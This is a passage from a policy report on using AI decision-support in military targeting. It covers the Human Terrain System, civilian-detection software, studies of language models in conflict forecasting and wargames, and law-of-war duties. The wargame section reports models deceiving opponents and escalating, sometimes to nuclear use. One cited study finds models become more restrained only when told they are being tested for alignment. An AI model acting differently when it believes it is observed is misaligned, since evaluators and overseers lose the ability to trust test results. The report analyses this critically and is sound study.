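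Flynn and colleagues wanted selected analysts to travel between units, as journalists do, and collect what people there knew. Each analyst would write about a whole district rather than a single topic, such as drug trafficking, across a province. Other staff, called information brokers, would pass the reports to whoever needed them. They still gave intelligence staff a large role in hunting enemy leaders, but claimed that merely killing insurgents usually creates more of them. The evidence from Vietnam, Chechnya and Pakistan is mixed and doesn't support so general a claim.

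A Pentagon spokesman welcomed the paper as candid self-criticism, according to CENTCOM, the US command responsible for the region. The paper's findings come from discussions with hundreds of people, and nobody had tested whether better district reports led to better decisions. The Takhar strike took place eight months after the paper came out, and such a report could have prevented it only if the special forces unit had read the report.

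### Social scientists in uniformed company

The US Army had already started a programme to bring in outside expertise, the Human Terrain System, which ran from February 2007 to September 2014. It attached small teams to combat units in Iraq and Afghanistan. The teams included anthropologists, sociologists, political scientists and linguists, who advised commanders about the local population.

In Paktia province in 2007, an anthropologist on one team noticed an unusually large number of poor widows, whose sons were under pressure to join the well-paid insurgents. Officers responded with job training for the widows. When a tribal elder was beheaded, others might have seen only general intimidation, but she interpreted it as an attempt to split the Zadran, one of the region's most powerful tribes. American and Afghan officials then concentrated on keeping the tribe united. A membership score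 would not have provided either insight. However, no published comparison shows whether the job training or the effort to keep the tribe united reduced violence.

The programme grew much faster than its leaders had planned. They intended to run five teams for two years on $20 million, but Central Command soon asked for a team in every brigade. The programme eventually had 31 teams and cost $150 million a year, so the annual cost per team rose from about $2 million to nearly $5 million. Its leaders called the early expansion a "catastrophic success" because the new organization had to find and train specialists for dozens of posts almost at once.

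Congress ordered an independent assessment from the Center for Naval Analyses, and a House committee restricted funding until it was finished. The assessors interviewed 19 of the 71 commanders the teams had supported. These interviews can show whether commanders found the teams useful, but not whether the teams' advice was correct. The assessors completed their report in October 2010. The Pentagon's technical information centre put it online in February 2011 but soon withdrew it.

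The work was also dangerous. Three of the programme's researchers died of injuries they suffered in 2008. One of them, Paula Loyd, was interviewing people in an Afghan village, accompanied by an American platoon, when a man set her on fire. After he was captured, one of her colleagues shot him dead and later pleaded guilty to voluntary manslaughter. Villagers could hardly regard researchers who arrived with soldiers as neutral, which must have affected what some of them were willing to say.

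In October 2007 the executive board of the American Anthropological Association called the programme an "unacceptable application of anthropological expertise". Anthropologists have a duty not to harm the people they study, and the board feared that commanders could use the research to select people for attack. It also doubted that villagers in a war zone could freely refuse an interview. The Paktia research illustrates the first problem, because a list of widows whose sons might join the insurgents would help an officer plan either job training or night raids.

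Critics were thinking of Vietnam, where the United States ran a rural development programme called CORDS alongside the Phoenix Program. Phoenix used information from CORDS to find supporters of the Viet Cong and kill, capture or infiltrate them. An early article promoting the Human Terrain System had called it "a CORDS for the 21st Century". This precedent makes the critics' fear reasonable, though it doesn't prove that a team's report ever led to a killing.

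The programme's leaders replied that its purpose was to inform commanders, not to choose targets. Montgomery McFate, an anthropologist who helped found it, argued that American forces were making serious mistakes because they did not understand the societies around them, and that her profession should help. This is a good argument for giving commanders local knowledge, but it does not answer the objection about control, because a researcher working for a brigade cannot decide what the brigade does with her notes. Storing the notes separately and strictly limiting access to them might reduce the danger, but it would also make it harder for a targeting team to learn that a suspect was harmless.

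### Software that looks for civilians

*Fixing Intel* described a mass of written reports and too few people to read them. Language models can now read large numbers of documents quickly. Palantir, the company behind the Maven Smart System, provides one of the clearest public examples of software built to do this. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes two tools that Palantir engineers demonstrated in June 2025.

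The Collateral Concern Check searches the area around a proposed target for places where civilians might gather. It always uses the No Strike List, a worldwide record of protected civilian sites, and a command can add other lists. The command decides how far to search and how many times to run the check before an attack.

The No Strike List can be out of date. Palantir's Target Workbench, an application the US Air Force uses, therefore offers optional AI tools that search less orderly material, including aid workers' PDFs, news stories, photographs, videos and social media posts. If a post indicates that families are sheltering in a warehouse, the software can mark a possible civilian presence there. A targeting officer confirms or rejects the mark, and later checks can use confirmed marks.

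These are the vendor's descriptions of its own products. The magazine reports no independent test of how many civilians the software finds or misses, or how often it marks an empty building. Such a search might have found the website of the school in Minab, but only if it covered Iranian sites, and somebody would still have had to reopen the target file. A search can also show that people are present without explaining why they have gathered, as the drone video did at Datta Khel.

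David Deptula, a retired general who directed air operations early in the Afghan war, welcomed the tools but said that policy, rather than a lack of intelligence, had limited strikes then. He recalled planners in 2015 telling him that approval for a target in Syria could take more than 45 days, because some targets required complete certainty that no civilian would be harmed. Searching social media faster would not shorten such a delay, because it cannot provide that certainty.

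Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, which campaigns for fewer civilian casualties, also sees possible benefits in AI. For example, it could help forces model how a weapon would damage civilian infrastructure. But she sees a tension between AI's speed and the need to examine the human environment thoroughly.

The anthropologists' objection applies to this software too. An aid agency may publish the location of a camp so that donors send food and armies stay away. If an armed force also searches the agency's reports for signs of fighters, local people may stop talking to aid workers, which would make the reports less useful for protecting anyone.

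### Can a language model forecast violence?

Yossi Sariel's claim that a machine "can't understand context" dates from 2021, before the current generation of language models. Parts of the claim are testable. A model that understands a conflict well should be able to predict when violence will increase, interpret reports from the area and give similar advice when the relevant facts have not changed.

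In *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, Nemkova (2026) tested whether GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B could predict escalation in 22 countries, defined as deaths from armed conflict over 30 days exceeding 130 per cent of the recent level. Of the 660 test cases, 132 were escalations. She compared the models with logistic regression, a simple statistical method that received eleven measures of recent violence but no country names.

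The table gives F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and combine the share of escalations a method catches with the share of its warnings that are correct.

| Method | Information supplied | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Predict escalation every time | None | 0.333 |
| GPT-4o | Country and dates | 0.333 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Country and dates | 0.374 |
| GPT-4o | Country, dates and earlier monthly event counts | 0.168 |
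| Llama 3.3 70B | Country, dates and earlier monthly event counts | 0.252 |
| Logistic regression | Eleven measures of recent violence | 0.402 |

The language models seem to have relied on countries' reputations. Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases from the seven countries with the least English-language news coverage for their level of violence, including Somalia and Yemen. GPT-4o never predicted escalation in the 120 cases from Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland, so it missed all five that occurred there. An analyst who treats a whole district as a stronghold makes much the same mistake.

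The comparison with logistic regression is less fair than Nemkova suggests. She writes that the language models had all the information the regression had, but in the first test they received no recent figures. In the second, they received three monthly counts of events from before the period that the regression used, and no counts of deaths. Both language models date from 2024. The study is good evidence against asking a model to forecast from a country's name alone, but weaker evidence about how a newer model would perform with a full set of current reports.

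The regression was not very accurate either. Its published scores imply that it caught about 59 per cent of the escalations and that only about 30 per cent of its warnings were right. That might be enough to decide which countries an analyst should examine first, but a commander could not use the regression to judge whether a particular strike would start a feud.

*Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (2025) distinguishes what a model retains from its training from what it can work out when researchers supply recent news. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, tested the second ability with newer models during the 2026 war with Iran. The war started after the models' training ended, so they could not have memorized its course. The researchers chose 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March, supplied news published before each, and asked 42 questions whose answers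 they could later check. The pool of articles grew from 158 to 1,787.

The models' answers were often more sophisticated than a news summary. Claude Sonnet 4.6's output included the point that insurers could effectively close the Strait of Hormuz by refusing to cover ships, even if Iran did not block it. GPT-5.4 predicted that a gas shortage would lead Europe and Asia to bid against each other, and that poorer buyers would run short first.

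The models were less reliable on politics. Gemini 3.1 Flash rated Britain fairly likely to join the war directly, partly because opposition politicians were demanding it. By contrast, Claude and GPT-5.4 gave more weight to Britain's decision to stay out of the first strikes and its lack of warships in the Gulf. Before the war, their assessments also differed on how seriously to take reports of progress in the Geneva talks.

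Li and colleagues assessed the models' answers mainly by reading them themselves, and they chose which passages to quote. They say they did not intend the study as a benchmark. It shows that models can connect facts in news reports and draw sensible conclusions from them, but it does not measure how often those conclusions are right. Its questions also concern governments and markets that thousands of journalists cover, so it is weak evidence of how well models would interpret a dispute between clans in North Waziristan.

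### Reading local reports, languages and dialects

Interpreting a conflict report starts with working out what happened. In *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, Muki and Owolabi (2026) asked language models to sort 1,000 events from Nigeria and 1,000 from Cameroon into six categories, including battles, protests and violence against civilians. The events came from ACLED, a project whose researchers record political violence around the world.

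Four small general-purpose models correctly classified 62 to 70 per cent of the Cameroonian events and 65 to 79 per cent of the Nigerian ones. Two models that the researchers had trained further on 81,104 African events classified 94 to 97 per cent correctly. Training on regional data can therefore greatly improve accuracy. But the training and test events came from the same project, so the models may have learned its style and coding rules without becoming equally good at interpreting village newspapers.

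The general models' mistakes followed a pattern. Gemma, a small Google model, classed 62 of 339 battles in Cameroon as attacks on civilians but never classed an attack on civilians as a battle. If a force used Gemma's output to judge an armed group, the group would seem crueller than it was, which could wrongly discourage a commander from negotiating.

Loaded wording also changed how the models classified events. When the researchers added "unprovoked" or "using excessive force" to descriptions of Nigerian events, the classification changed about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 4.4 per cent after neutral edits. The highest rate in the study, 66.7 per cent for "violating human rights", comes from only six cases. Reports from a war are full of such phrases because each side wants readers to blame the other.

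Muki and Owolabi also report that models are biased towards governments, but their main measure exaggerates the bias. In Nigeria, one of the specialized models used the label "violence against civilians" 31 percentage points less often for state forces than for other groups. The same model was right about 97 per cent of the time, so most of that gap must come from real differences between the events. Better evidence comes from cases in which civilians really were attacked, where Mistral, another of the small models, identified the violence 22.5 percentage points less often when state forces were responsible.

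These models have between three and seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and are much weaker than the leading models of 2026. The results matter most for a unit that needs a small model because it has no reliable connection to a data centre.

The study also provides little evidence about how models handle local languages, because researchers gather the reports and put them into standard prose before a model reads an ACLED summary. Israel's intelligence service found existing models inadequate for spoken Arabic dialects, and no public evaluation appears to show how well the newest models interpret the dialect, slang and jokes in intercepted calls.

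Fluency in a language would not be enough, because the language of a question can affect a model's judgement. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) cites research in which models expressed different values when asked in Arabic than when asked in English. A staff with Arabic speakers could ask the same question in both languages and consult a person if the answers conflict.

### Judgement in simulated crises

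Language models did poorly in early tests of crisis judgement. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which five models managed countries through a 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to war. All five tended to escalate suddenly, sometimes with nuclear weapons, and the researchers found no predictable pattern.

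In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a more elaborate test with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In 21 games, the models played leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program simulated an accident by replacing a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose action was changed knew about the replacement.

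The models often reasoned about what the opponent believed, and some tried to deceive it. But none chose accommodation or withdrawal, even when losing badly. At most, they reduced the level of violence. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than compliance.

Time limits changed the results considerably. Claude won all six of its open-ended games against the other models but only two of six with a time limit. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games but won six of eight with a limit. The number of games is small, and winning a game is not the same as giving good advice, but an officer who tells a model he needs an answer by noon might get a different recommendation because of the deadline alone.

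Payne's tournament had no human players, so it cannot show that people would have been more restrained. He cites a 2024 experiment in which models handling a crisis between the United States and China were significantly more aggressive than national security experts. Those models are now old, and the difference may not be the same for current ones.

The most recent test is much simpler. Chupilkin (*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, 2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. He set each of five factors to low or high: the chance of success, domestic support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost. Each model rated all 32 combinations ten times. He then repeated the test with one sentence added at the start: "You are tested for alignment with human values".

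The average score fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model became less willing to fight. The chance of success had the largest effect on 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but when it was included, civilian deaths had the largest effect on 12. This was mainly because the models gave less weight to success and public support. On average, the relative weight they gave to civilian deaths did not clearly change.

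Chupilkin warns that low scores do not make the models safe for military use, since the question contains almost no detail and forces them to answer with a number. The result matters for testing models before buying them, because a model may show more restraint in a test whose purpose is obvious than it will in a headquarters, where users don't mention human values.

On this evidence, Sariel's statement is too sweeping. Current models can explain how one part of a crisis affects another if they are given enough news, and specialized training can teach even a small model to sort local events accurately. But their judgements are still too sensitive to wording and deadlines for a staff to give one answer the same weight as an experienced district officer's opinion. The officer also has biases, but a colleague can ask her how she knows something and whom she has spoken to.

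### People who leave few digital traces

A model cannot learn about a dispute that nobody has described. Nemkova calculated the number of English-language news articles per recorded conflict event in each country between January 2020 and February 2026. Myanmar had 0.29 articles per event and Israel had 63.9, more than 200 times as many. The least-covered conflicts were in sub-Saharan Africa, Myanmar and Yemen.

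The ratio is a crude measure. It is high for Poland because Poland has had few violent events, and it doesn't count local journalism, which may be excellent. But much of language models' training text is in English, so it probably includes far less about Myanmar's war than about Israel's. The real gap could be even wider, since ACLED also misses more events in places with few journalists.

For a decision about one building or one man, differences within a country matter more than differences between countries. Unlike the school in Minab, the jirga in Datta Khel probably left no trace online before it met. People who share a relative's phone, cannot read, or avoid social media for fear of an armed group leave few traces of their own. Phone-location data may show one device in a house where ten people sleep, or an empty street where there is a crowd if the network fails.

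A search that finds no civilians is therefore much less reassuring in some places than in others. Suppose that two districts each have 1,000 buildings, 400 of which contain civilians, and that software never marks a building without civilians. In a well-connected town, the software finds traces of civilians in 80 per cent of the buildings they occupy. Civilians would still be inside 80 of the 680 unmarked buildings, or about 12 per cent. In a poor rural district, it finds traces in only 20 per cent. It would mark fewer buildings there, but civilians would be inside 320 of the 920 unmarked ones, or about 35 per cent.

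More software of the same kind would not find a family with no phone and no seat at the local meeting, and several websites may all repeat one official's statement. Human sources can miss such a family too. An elder who attends every meeting may say little about the tenants on his land. American forces used female engagement teams to speak to Afghan women whom male soldiers could not easily approach, but Flynn and colleagues listed the teams' reports among the neglected sources. Somebody usually has to visit to find out about the family, and if a visit is too dangerous, planners should allow for the possibility that the family is at home.

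## What do the law and military policy require?

The law of war requires a commander to find out certain things about a target and the people around it before he attacks. He cannot pass his legal duties on to his analysts or their software. The main treaty is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions that more than 170 states have joined. The United States and Iran signed it but never ratified it, and Israel has not signed it. All three must still follow customary law, the rules that states observe because they regard them as legally binding.

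The treaty also mainly covers wars between states, so it did not directly govern most of the fighting against armed groups in Afghanistan, Pakistan and Somalia. But the ICRC considers the treaty's central rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions to be customary law in both kinds of war.

### Doubt about who someone is

Under Article 50, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat him as one. Article 52 contains a similar presumption for houses, schools and other buildings that normally have a civilian use.

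States disagree about how much doubt triggers the rule. When Britain ratified the treaty, it declared that the presumption about people applies only if substantial doubt remains after a commander has assessed the available information, and that it does not override the commander's duty to protect his troops. The Pentagon's law of war manual used to state that customary law contained no such presumption. The July 2023 revision instructs commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military targets.

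Neither the treaty nor the manual gives a percentage. In the invented province, 65 per cent of the people on the model's list belong to the armed group. If a commander knows nothing else about a man on that list, there is a 35 per cent chance that the man is not even a member, which surely counts as substantial doubt. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the treaty says that even slight doubt about a target obliges those planning an attack to ask for more information. They mostly need context, such as the man's role in the group.

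The presumption protects people only if someone doubts that the target is military. A planner who read that the school in Minab was a military facility would have had no reason to apply the rule about schools.

### Expected harm and feasible checks

Article 51 prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". A commander therefore has to know who is near the target and what civilians depend on it for. If bombing a power station would foreseeably kill patients in a hospital it supplies, the American manual requires the commander to count those deaths, though it limits the assessment to immediate or direct harm. The British manual gives the example of a fuel depot whose burning contents could flow into a residential area.

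The standard American and NATO method for estimating civilian harm considers the weapon, the surrounding buildings and how many people they normally hold. It doesn't cover effects farther away, such as those on a distant hospital, so somebody else has to identify them. The method also relies on correct labels. If analysts have recorded a house as part of a barracks, the estimate leaves out the family living there.

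Article 57 requires planners to do "everything feasible" to verify that a target is military. They must also choose weapons and tactics that limit civilian harm, and call off an attack if they learn that the target is civilian. They must give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit. To do this, they need to know what language those civilians speak, whether they can read and how they get news. The United States accepts that customary law requires it to take feasible precautions to verify targets.

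What is feasible depends on the time, information and equipment available. The German legal researcher Natali Gbele writes in *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026) that checking the school against public sources appears to have been feasible. She also argues that a commander must check both the target and the reliability of any AI system that helped select it. A commander in the field can't test a model, so the people who buy and approve it would have to do most of that work.

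The time available to verify a target can range from two minutes for a unit under rocket fire to months for a staff preparing the first day of a war. The treaty does not specify how much a force must slow down to allow more checking.

### When may a commander trust an assessment?

The ICRC's commentary acknowledges that commanders seldom see a target themselves, but says they remain responsible and must seriously check the accuracy of the information they receive. Under the 2004 British manual, a commander who makes reasonable efforts to gather intelligence, reviews it and concludes in good faith that a target is military does not automatically break the law if that conclusion is wrong. The American manual also uses a good-faith standard. Some lawyers think this requires the commander's belief to be reasonable as well as honest, while others think honesty is enough, which would excuse a commander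 who was sincere but careless.

American intelligence agencies require analysts to describe the quality of their sources, distinguish evidence from assumptions, consider other explanations and express their uncertainty. These standards indicate what a reasonable commander could ask for. For a membership score, analysts would have to explain which journeys and contacts produced it and what else might account for them, because the commander would otherwise have little to assess.

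The words used to express probability can also mislead. In American intelligence reports, "likely" covers probabilities from 55 to 80 per cent, so a man described as "likely" to be a fighter may have only a 55 per cent chance of being one. Analysts state their confidence in a judgement separately, and they sometimes confuse it with probability. Before the Kabul strike in 2021, the officer who approved it heard that the team was "beyond reasonably certain" it had the right car.

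When an assessment is uncertain, a commander can ask for a different kind of evidence. An intercepted radar signal might justify photographing the site, and the photograph might show a block of flats beside the radar. Commanders should also have old targets reviewed at reasonable intervals.

Several sources can agree and still be wrong. Before an air strike at Baghuz, in Syria, in 2019, an allied militia gave assurances that no civilians were in the area, American special forces reported seeing none, and drone video showed none. Estimates of the civilian dead range from four to 64. A later review by an American general found that the ground commander had relied on inaccurate data "through no fault of his own". If the review is right, a commander can act reasonably and still kill civilians.

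Ignorance is harder to excuse when the command created it. Gbele cites a report for the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which said that commanders must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating information about targets. Yet commanders' lists of priority questions for intelligence staff mostly concern the enemy and rarely mention civilian life. RAND found that before the 2017 battle for Raqqa, in Syria, American operations there had focused on senior terrorist leaders rather than on understanding the civilian environment.

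### Can software weaken these duties?

Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, argue that decision-support systems may limit or even exclude human involvement in decisions that have legal consequences. On the reported Israeli evidence, such systems help to identify, select and nominate targets. Lawyers have concentrated on autonomous weapons and tended to regard decision-support systems as harmless aids. If an officer has 20 seconds to approve each name on a list compiled by software, the officer formally makes the decision, but perhaps without anyone having taken the precautions Article 57 requires.

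The case study relies on accounts that Israel disputes, so it is weaker evidence of what happened in Gaza than of what could happen in any army.

The American government emphasizes who is responsible. Lyngaas's *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* explains that the law sets no explicit limits on where in the targeting process a force may use AI, but commanders are responsible for lethal decisions and their results. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "humans make decisions". Gary Corn, a former legal adviser at the Pentagon, said an investigation into the Minab strike would examine whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI output behind it.

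Dorsey and Bo could accept most of this as a description of the law. Their concern is whether the person responsible has really exercised judgement. Holding him responsible afterwards also depends on records of what he saw, how long he had and whether he overrode a warning. Without these records, an investigator may be unable to tell a reasonable mistake from an approval given without looking.

### What the law leaves to policy

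The table applies these rules to a planned strike on the leader of the Hill Guard, the invented armed group.

| Question | Does the law of war require an answer? |
|---|---|
| Does he command fighters or run a school? | Yes, to decide whether he is a lawful target |
| Who sleeps in or near his house? | Yes, to estimate civilian harm |
| Would the strike cut off a hospital's power? | Yes, if this is foreseeable |
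| Can the villagers read a warning leaflet? | Yes, if circumstances permit a warning |
| Would his death end ceasefire talks? | Generally no |
| Would his relatives join the group? | Generally no |
| Would the host government withdraw its support? | Generally no |

The law covers a target's status and the civilian harm an attack may cause, but leaves wider political judgement mostly to governments and commanders. It prohibits attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the "concrete and direct" military advantage anticipated. Under the ICRC's commentary, that phrase excludes advantages that appear only in the long term, and long-term disadvantages would presumably not count either. This weakens the argument that a strike which brings the enemy new recruits has little military advantage, and that less civilian harm is therefore enough to make it excessive. A commander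 could comply with the law and still carry out strikes that prolong the war.

### American rules on military AI

The Pentagon's best-known rule on the subject, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012 and was updated in 2023. It requires the designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Lyngaas points out that "appropriate" is open to interpretation.

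The directive covers weapons. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that lawmakers want to extend it to software for planning and target development. At present, a program that ranks people as targets for a pilot to bomb can fall outside the directive, even though it can greatly influence who dies.

Hegseth's 2026 AI strategy emphasizes speed. In it, he calls for an "AI-first" force, promises to remove bureaucratic barriers, and directs officials to write "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts. In February the Pentagon rejected safeguards that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, had proposed for its contract, then designated the company a supply chain risk, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). If lawful use is the only limit on a model, gaps in the law matter more.

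ExecutiveGov's *AFMC Issues Data Strategy & Implementation Plan* reports that the Air Force command that develops and maintains equipment still tells staff to follow responsible-AI guidance from 2021 and to register every use of AI.

### The civilian-harm plan and its reduction

The American policy that came closest to requiring social context was the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan. Just Security recounts that Congress ordered a policy on civilian harm in 2018, and that the Pentagon issued the plan in 2022 after press investigations of mistaken strikes. The plan told staffs to study the "civilian environment", which covers the population and the organizations, infrastructure and services it depends on. This included mapping civilians' locations in real time before an attack, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026).

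The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, published an evaluation of the plan in May 2026. Stars and Stripes (2026), a newspaper for American forces, reports that the inspectors found progress until 2025, including a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. After February 2025, senior officials proposed major changes. Hegseth announced no decision, but funding ended. Al Jazeera says that the department had not fully met any of the plan's 11 main objectives by the end of 2025.

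The centre's staff fell from 40 to nine during 2025, and the equivalent staff at Central Command fell from ten to one, according to Truthout's *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*. Service members now use software, including the Maven Smart System, to assess the civilian environment, and few specialists remain to notice civilians the software misses.

The Pentagon also stopped funding a database of civilian harm. The Intercept (2026) reports that on the day the inspectors' findings appeared, the commander of the war in Iran said the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. The inspectors noted that the database could have helped corroborate them.

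Federal law still requires the centre, though the department asked Congress to repeal that requirement in May 2025. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told Army leaders that they were "in violation of the law right now", according to Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*. The inspectors warned more cautiously that the department might not be complying with its own policies, which are based on federal law.

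Nobody has measured how many lives the plan saved or would have saved. Officials told Allam that it would almost certainly have reduced civilian deaths. That is plausible, but the Pentagon never finished putting the plan into practice. David Deptula, the retired general who welcomed Palantir's tools, doubts that a system designed for counter-insurgency would suit the pace and scale of a war with China, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The plan is meant to work in both kinds of war. His objection has some merit for moving targets in a fast battle, but much less for buildings that a military has had on file for years.

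### The questions before Congress

In March 2026, more than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth whether Maven had identified the Minab school as a target and whether a person had verified it (Common Dreams, *Question for Hegseth*, 2026). At a hearing in September, witnesses said human approval might not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026).

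Both chambers put rules on military AI into their versions of the annual defence bill. According to Just Security, the Senate version would:

- cover AI used in targeting as well as autonomous weapons
- require commanders and operators to be able to supervise and stop a system's use of force
- train staff to question and override its output
- create a record of failures.

The House version would extend Directive 3000.09 to systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force, which would bring target lists under the directive.

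Neither approach would ensure that anyone looks for the missing context. Just Security notes that none of the Senate's separate AI bills systematically requires an assessment of how a system might harm civilians before a force uses it. The proposals also don't address the pace of AI-enabled campaigns and do little about mistakes in target development.

The two chambers then had to agree on one text, which they had not released as of early December 2026, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) explains that Democrats won both chambers in November, which puts Smith and Senator Jack Reed, who co-wrote one of the Senate's AI bills, in line to lead the armed services committees from January 2027.

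### NATO's wider definition

In 2021, NATO adopted principles for the responsible use of AI. One is that people should be able to understand and trace how a system produces its results. The principles apply to military AI in general, including decision-support systems, but they are brief and leave the details to individual allies.

NATO's guidance on protecting civilians is more useful for understanding a target group. Like the American plan, it considers the population's welfare, but its concept of the "human environment" also includes people's attitudes to each faction and their support for the mission. A staff that followed it would have some idea of how a village regards the Hill Guard before deciding whether to attack. The guidance does not require a commander to change his decision because of that information. Allies in the same headquarters may have different treaty duties, since most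 NATO members have joined Additional Protocol I but the United States and Türkiye have not.

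## How should the output and the context be combined, step by step?

A decision about a target group may draw on a membership score, an interpreter's knowledge of a man's job and a diplomat's guess about a ceasefire. Neither the law of war nor NATO's guidance explains how to combine them. Kruglanski and Gunaratna (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and human endeavor in counterterrorism*, argue that software contributes scale and speed while people contribute context and ethical judgement. Few would disagree, but a staff also has to know who writes down what, in which order, and what to do when the software's output and the context conflict. Published standards answer some of these questions. For the rest, a staff has to rely on proposals, and nobody appears to have tested the full sequence of steps.

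### What published guidance covers

The most useful standard is *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually called ICD 203, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). It binds the American intelligence agencies, which ODNI coordinates. The standard grew partly out of a mistaken October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. According to the National Intelligence University, the estimate stated how confident its writers were without explaining why. In 2004 Congress ordered checks on whether intelligence reports properly express uncertainty. The standards followed in 2007, and the director approved them again in 2015 and 2023, according to ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards*.

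ICD 203 contains nine rules for written analysis, on topics such as sources, rival explanations and uncertainty. The rules cover "methodologies" in general, which would include a scoring model, but don't address scores specifically. They apply to intelligence reports, so they may never affect what an operations officer does with a score he reads off a screen.

CSET's *AI for Military Decision-Making*, an April 2025 brief from a research centre at Georgetown University, is about the unit that uses the software. It makes five recommendations:

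- Commanders should decide when, where and under what conditions staff may use a system.
- Operators should train on its limits, and those involved in lethal operations should pass an examination.
- Units should go through regular certification.
- Each unit should have a responsible-AI officer.
- That officer should record errors and harm, much as the services already record accidents.

These measures would help a commander judge whether a unit is fit to use a scoring tool, but they don't cover what an analyst should do with one man's score. Unlike ICD 203, they are also not binding. SCSP's *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), a think-tank report on American and Australian intelligence, recommended that the agencies create new standards for analysis done with AI, which suggests its writers found the existing ones insufficient.

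NATO's Lessons Learned Portal holds a paper on "cognitive integration", a phrase that suggests the same aim of joining machine output to human understanding. JALLC, the NATO centre that manages the portal, describes it as a hub to which people can submit observations, lessons and related documents, so a paper's presence there does not make it NATO's position. For NATO doctrine, allies agree on a text and record their reservations, as the United States did with the targeting manual. Nothing public shows that the allies have adopted this paper, so a staff should treat it as its author's proposal. The alliance also has no common rules on the subject. Breaking Defense's *NATO needs policies, standards for sharing AI-enhanced geospatial intel* (2026) reports that each of the 32 members is responsible for its own policies on using AI and sharing the results.

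A procedure built from these sources could have nine steps:

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| 1. State the decision and its alternatives | Common in military planning |
| 2. Record what the output claims, its date and its gaps | ODNI requires this for sources and methods in general |
| 3. Have the analyst judge before she sees the score | Proposal |
| 4. List rival explanations | ODNI requires it |
| 5. Check that the sources are independent | Follows from ODNI's rules on sources, which do not mention repeated reports |
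| 6. Revise the estimate | ODNI requires a likelihood, but calculating it by odds is a proposal |
| 7. Assess the consequences separately | ODNI requires analysts to address implications, but keeping them separate is a proposal |
| 8. Record dissent | ODNI requires it for significant differences |
| 9. Set an expiry date and limit the number of reviews | Proposal |

### Before anyone sees the score

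Suppose software in the invented province has listed a man called Farid, who phones two of the armed group's commanders every week. About 65 per cent of the people on the list are members of the group.

The staff first writes down the decision it has to make, such as whether to detain Farid this week, keep watching him, ask the district governor about him or leave him alone. Knowing whether Farid is a member does not tell the staff which to choose. Each option requires different information. To detain him, the force needs to know where he sleeps and what legal grounds it has. To ask the governor, it needs to know whether the governor can keep a secret. The staff should also write down what it would lose by waiting a week, because otherwise everything on the list tends to look urgent.

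Next, somebody records what the software has actually produced. Intelligence staffs call the history of a piece of information its provenance: where it came from, when somebody collected it and what it was derived from. Farid's record might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | His phone's activity resembles that of known members, with a score of 0.83 |
| Threshold for the list | 0.80 |
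| Date of the score | 4 May |
| Phone records used | 1 February to 30 April |
| Examples used in training | Members identified up to two years ago |
| Last check of the list | March, when about 65 per cent of names were right |
| Gaps | Who held the phone, what he said, why he called |

The record needs several dates because the newest one alone can make old information look current. Farid's score is from 4 May, but it depends on information about the armed group that may be two years old. Similarly, a planner may see that somebody opened a target file yesterday and not realize that the label inside it is ten years old.

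The analyst then forms a view of Farid before seeing the score. The experiments on human reviewers suggest, but do not prove, that answering before seeing advice makes people less likely to follow it when it is wrong. ODNI tells analysts to watch for the influence of existing judgements, but does not tell anyone to hide those judgements from them. A colleague could remove the score and the phone records from the file, leaving Farid's job, family, reputation and any interviews. The analyst writes down what she thinks he does, how sure she is and what would change her mind, and only then opens the rest.

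The analyst would still guess that the software had flagged the man, since his file would not otherwise be on her desk. The staff could make this less obvious by mixing in files on people the force has already cleared. Adding one such file for every three real ones would increase the work by a third, but the command would learn how often each analyst mistakes a cleared person for a member, feedback that reviewers in a war rarely get.

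### What else could explain it?

ODNI requires analysts to "identify and assess plausible alternative hypotheses". One established way to do this is a grid developed by Richards Heuer, a CIA officer, with the possible explanations along the top and the evidence down the side. Farid's might start like this:

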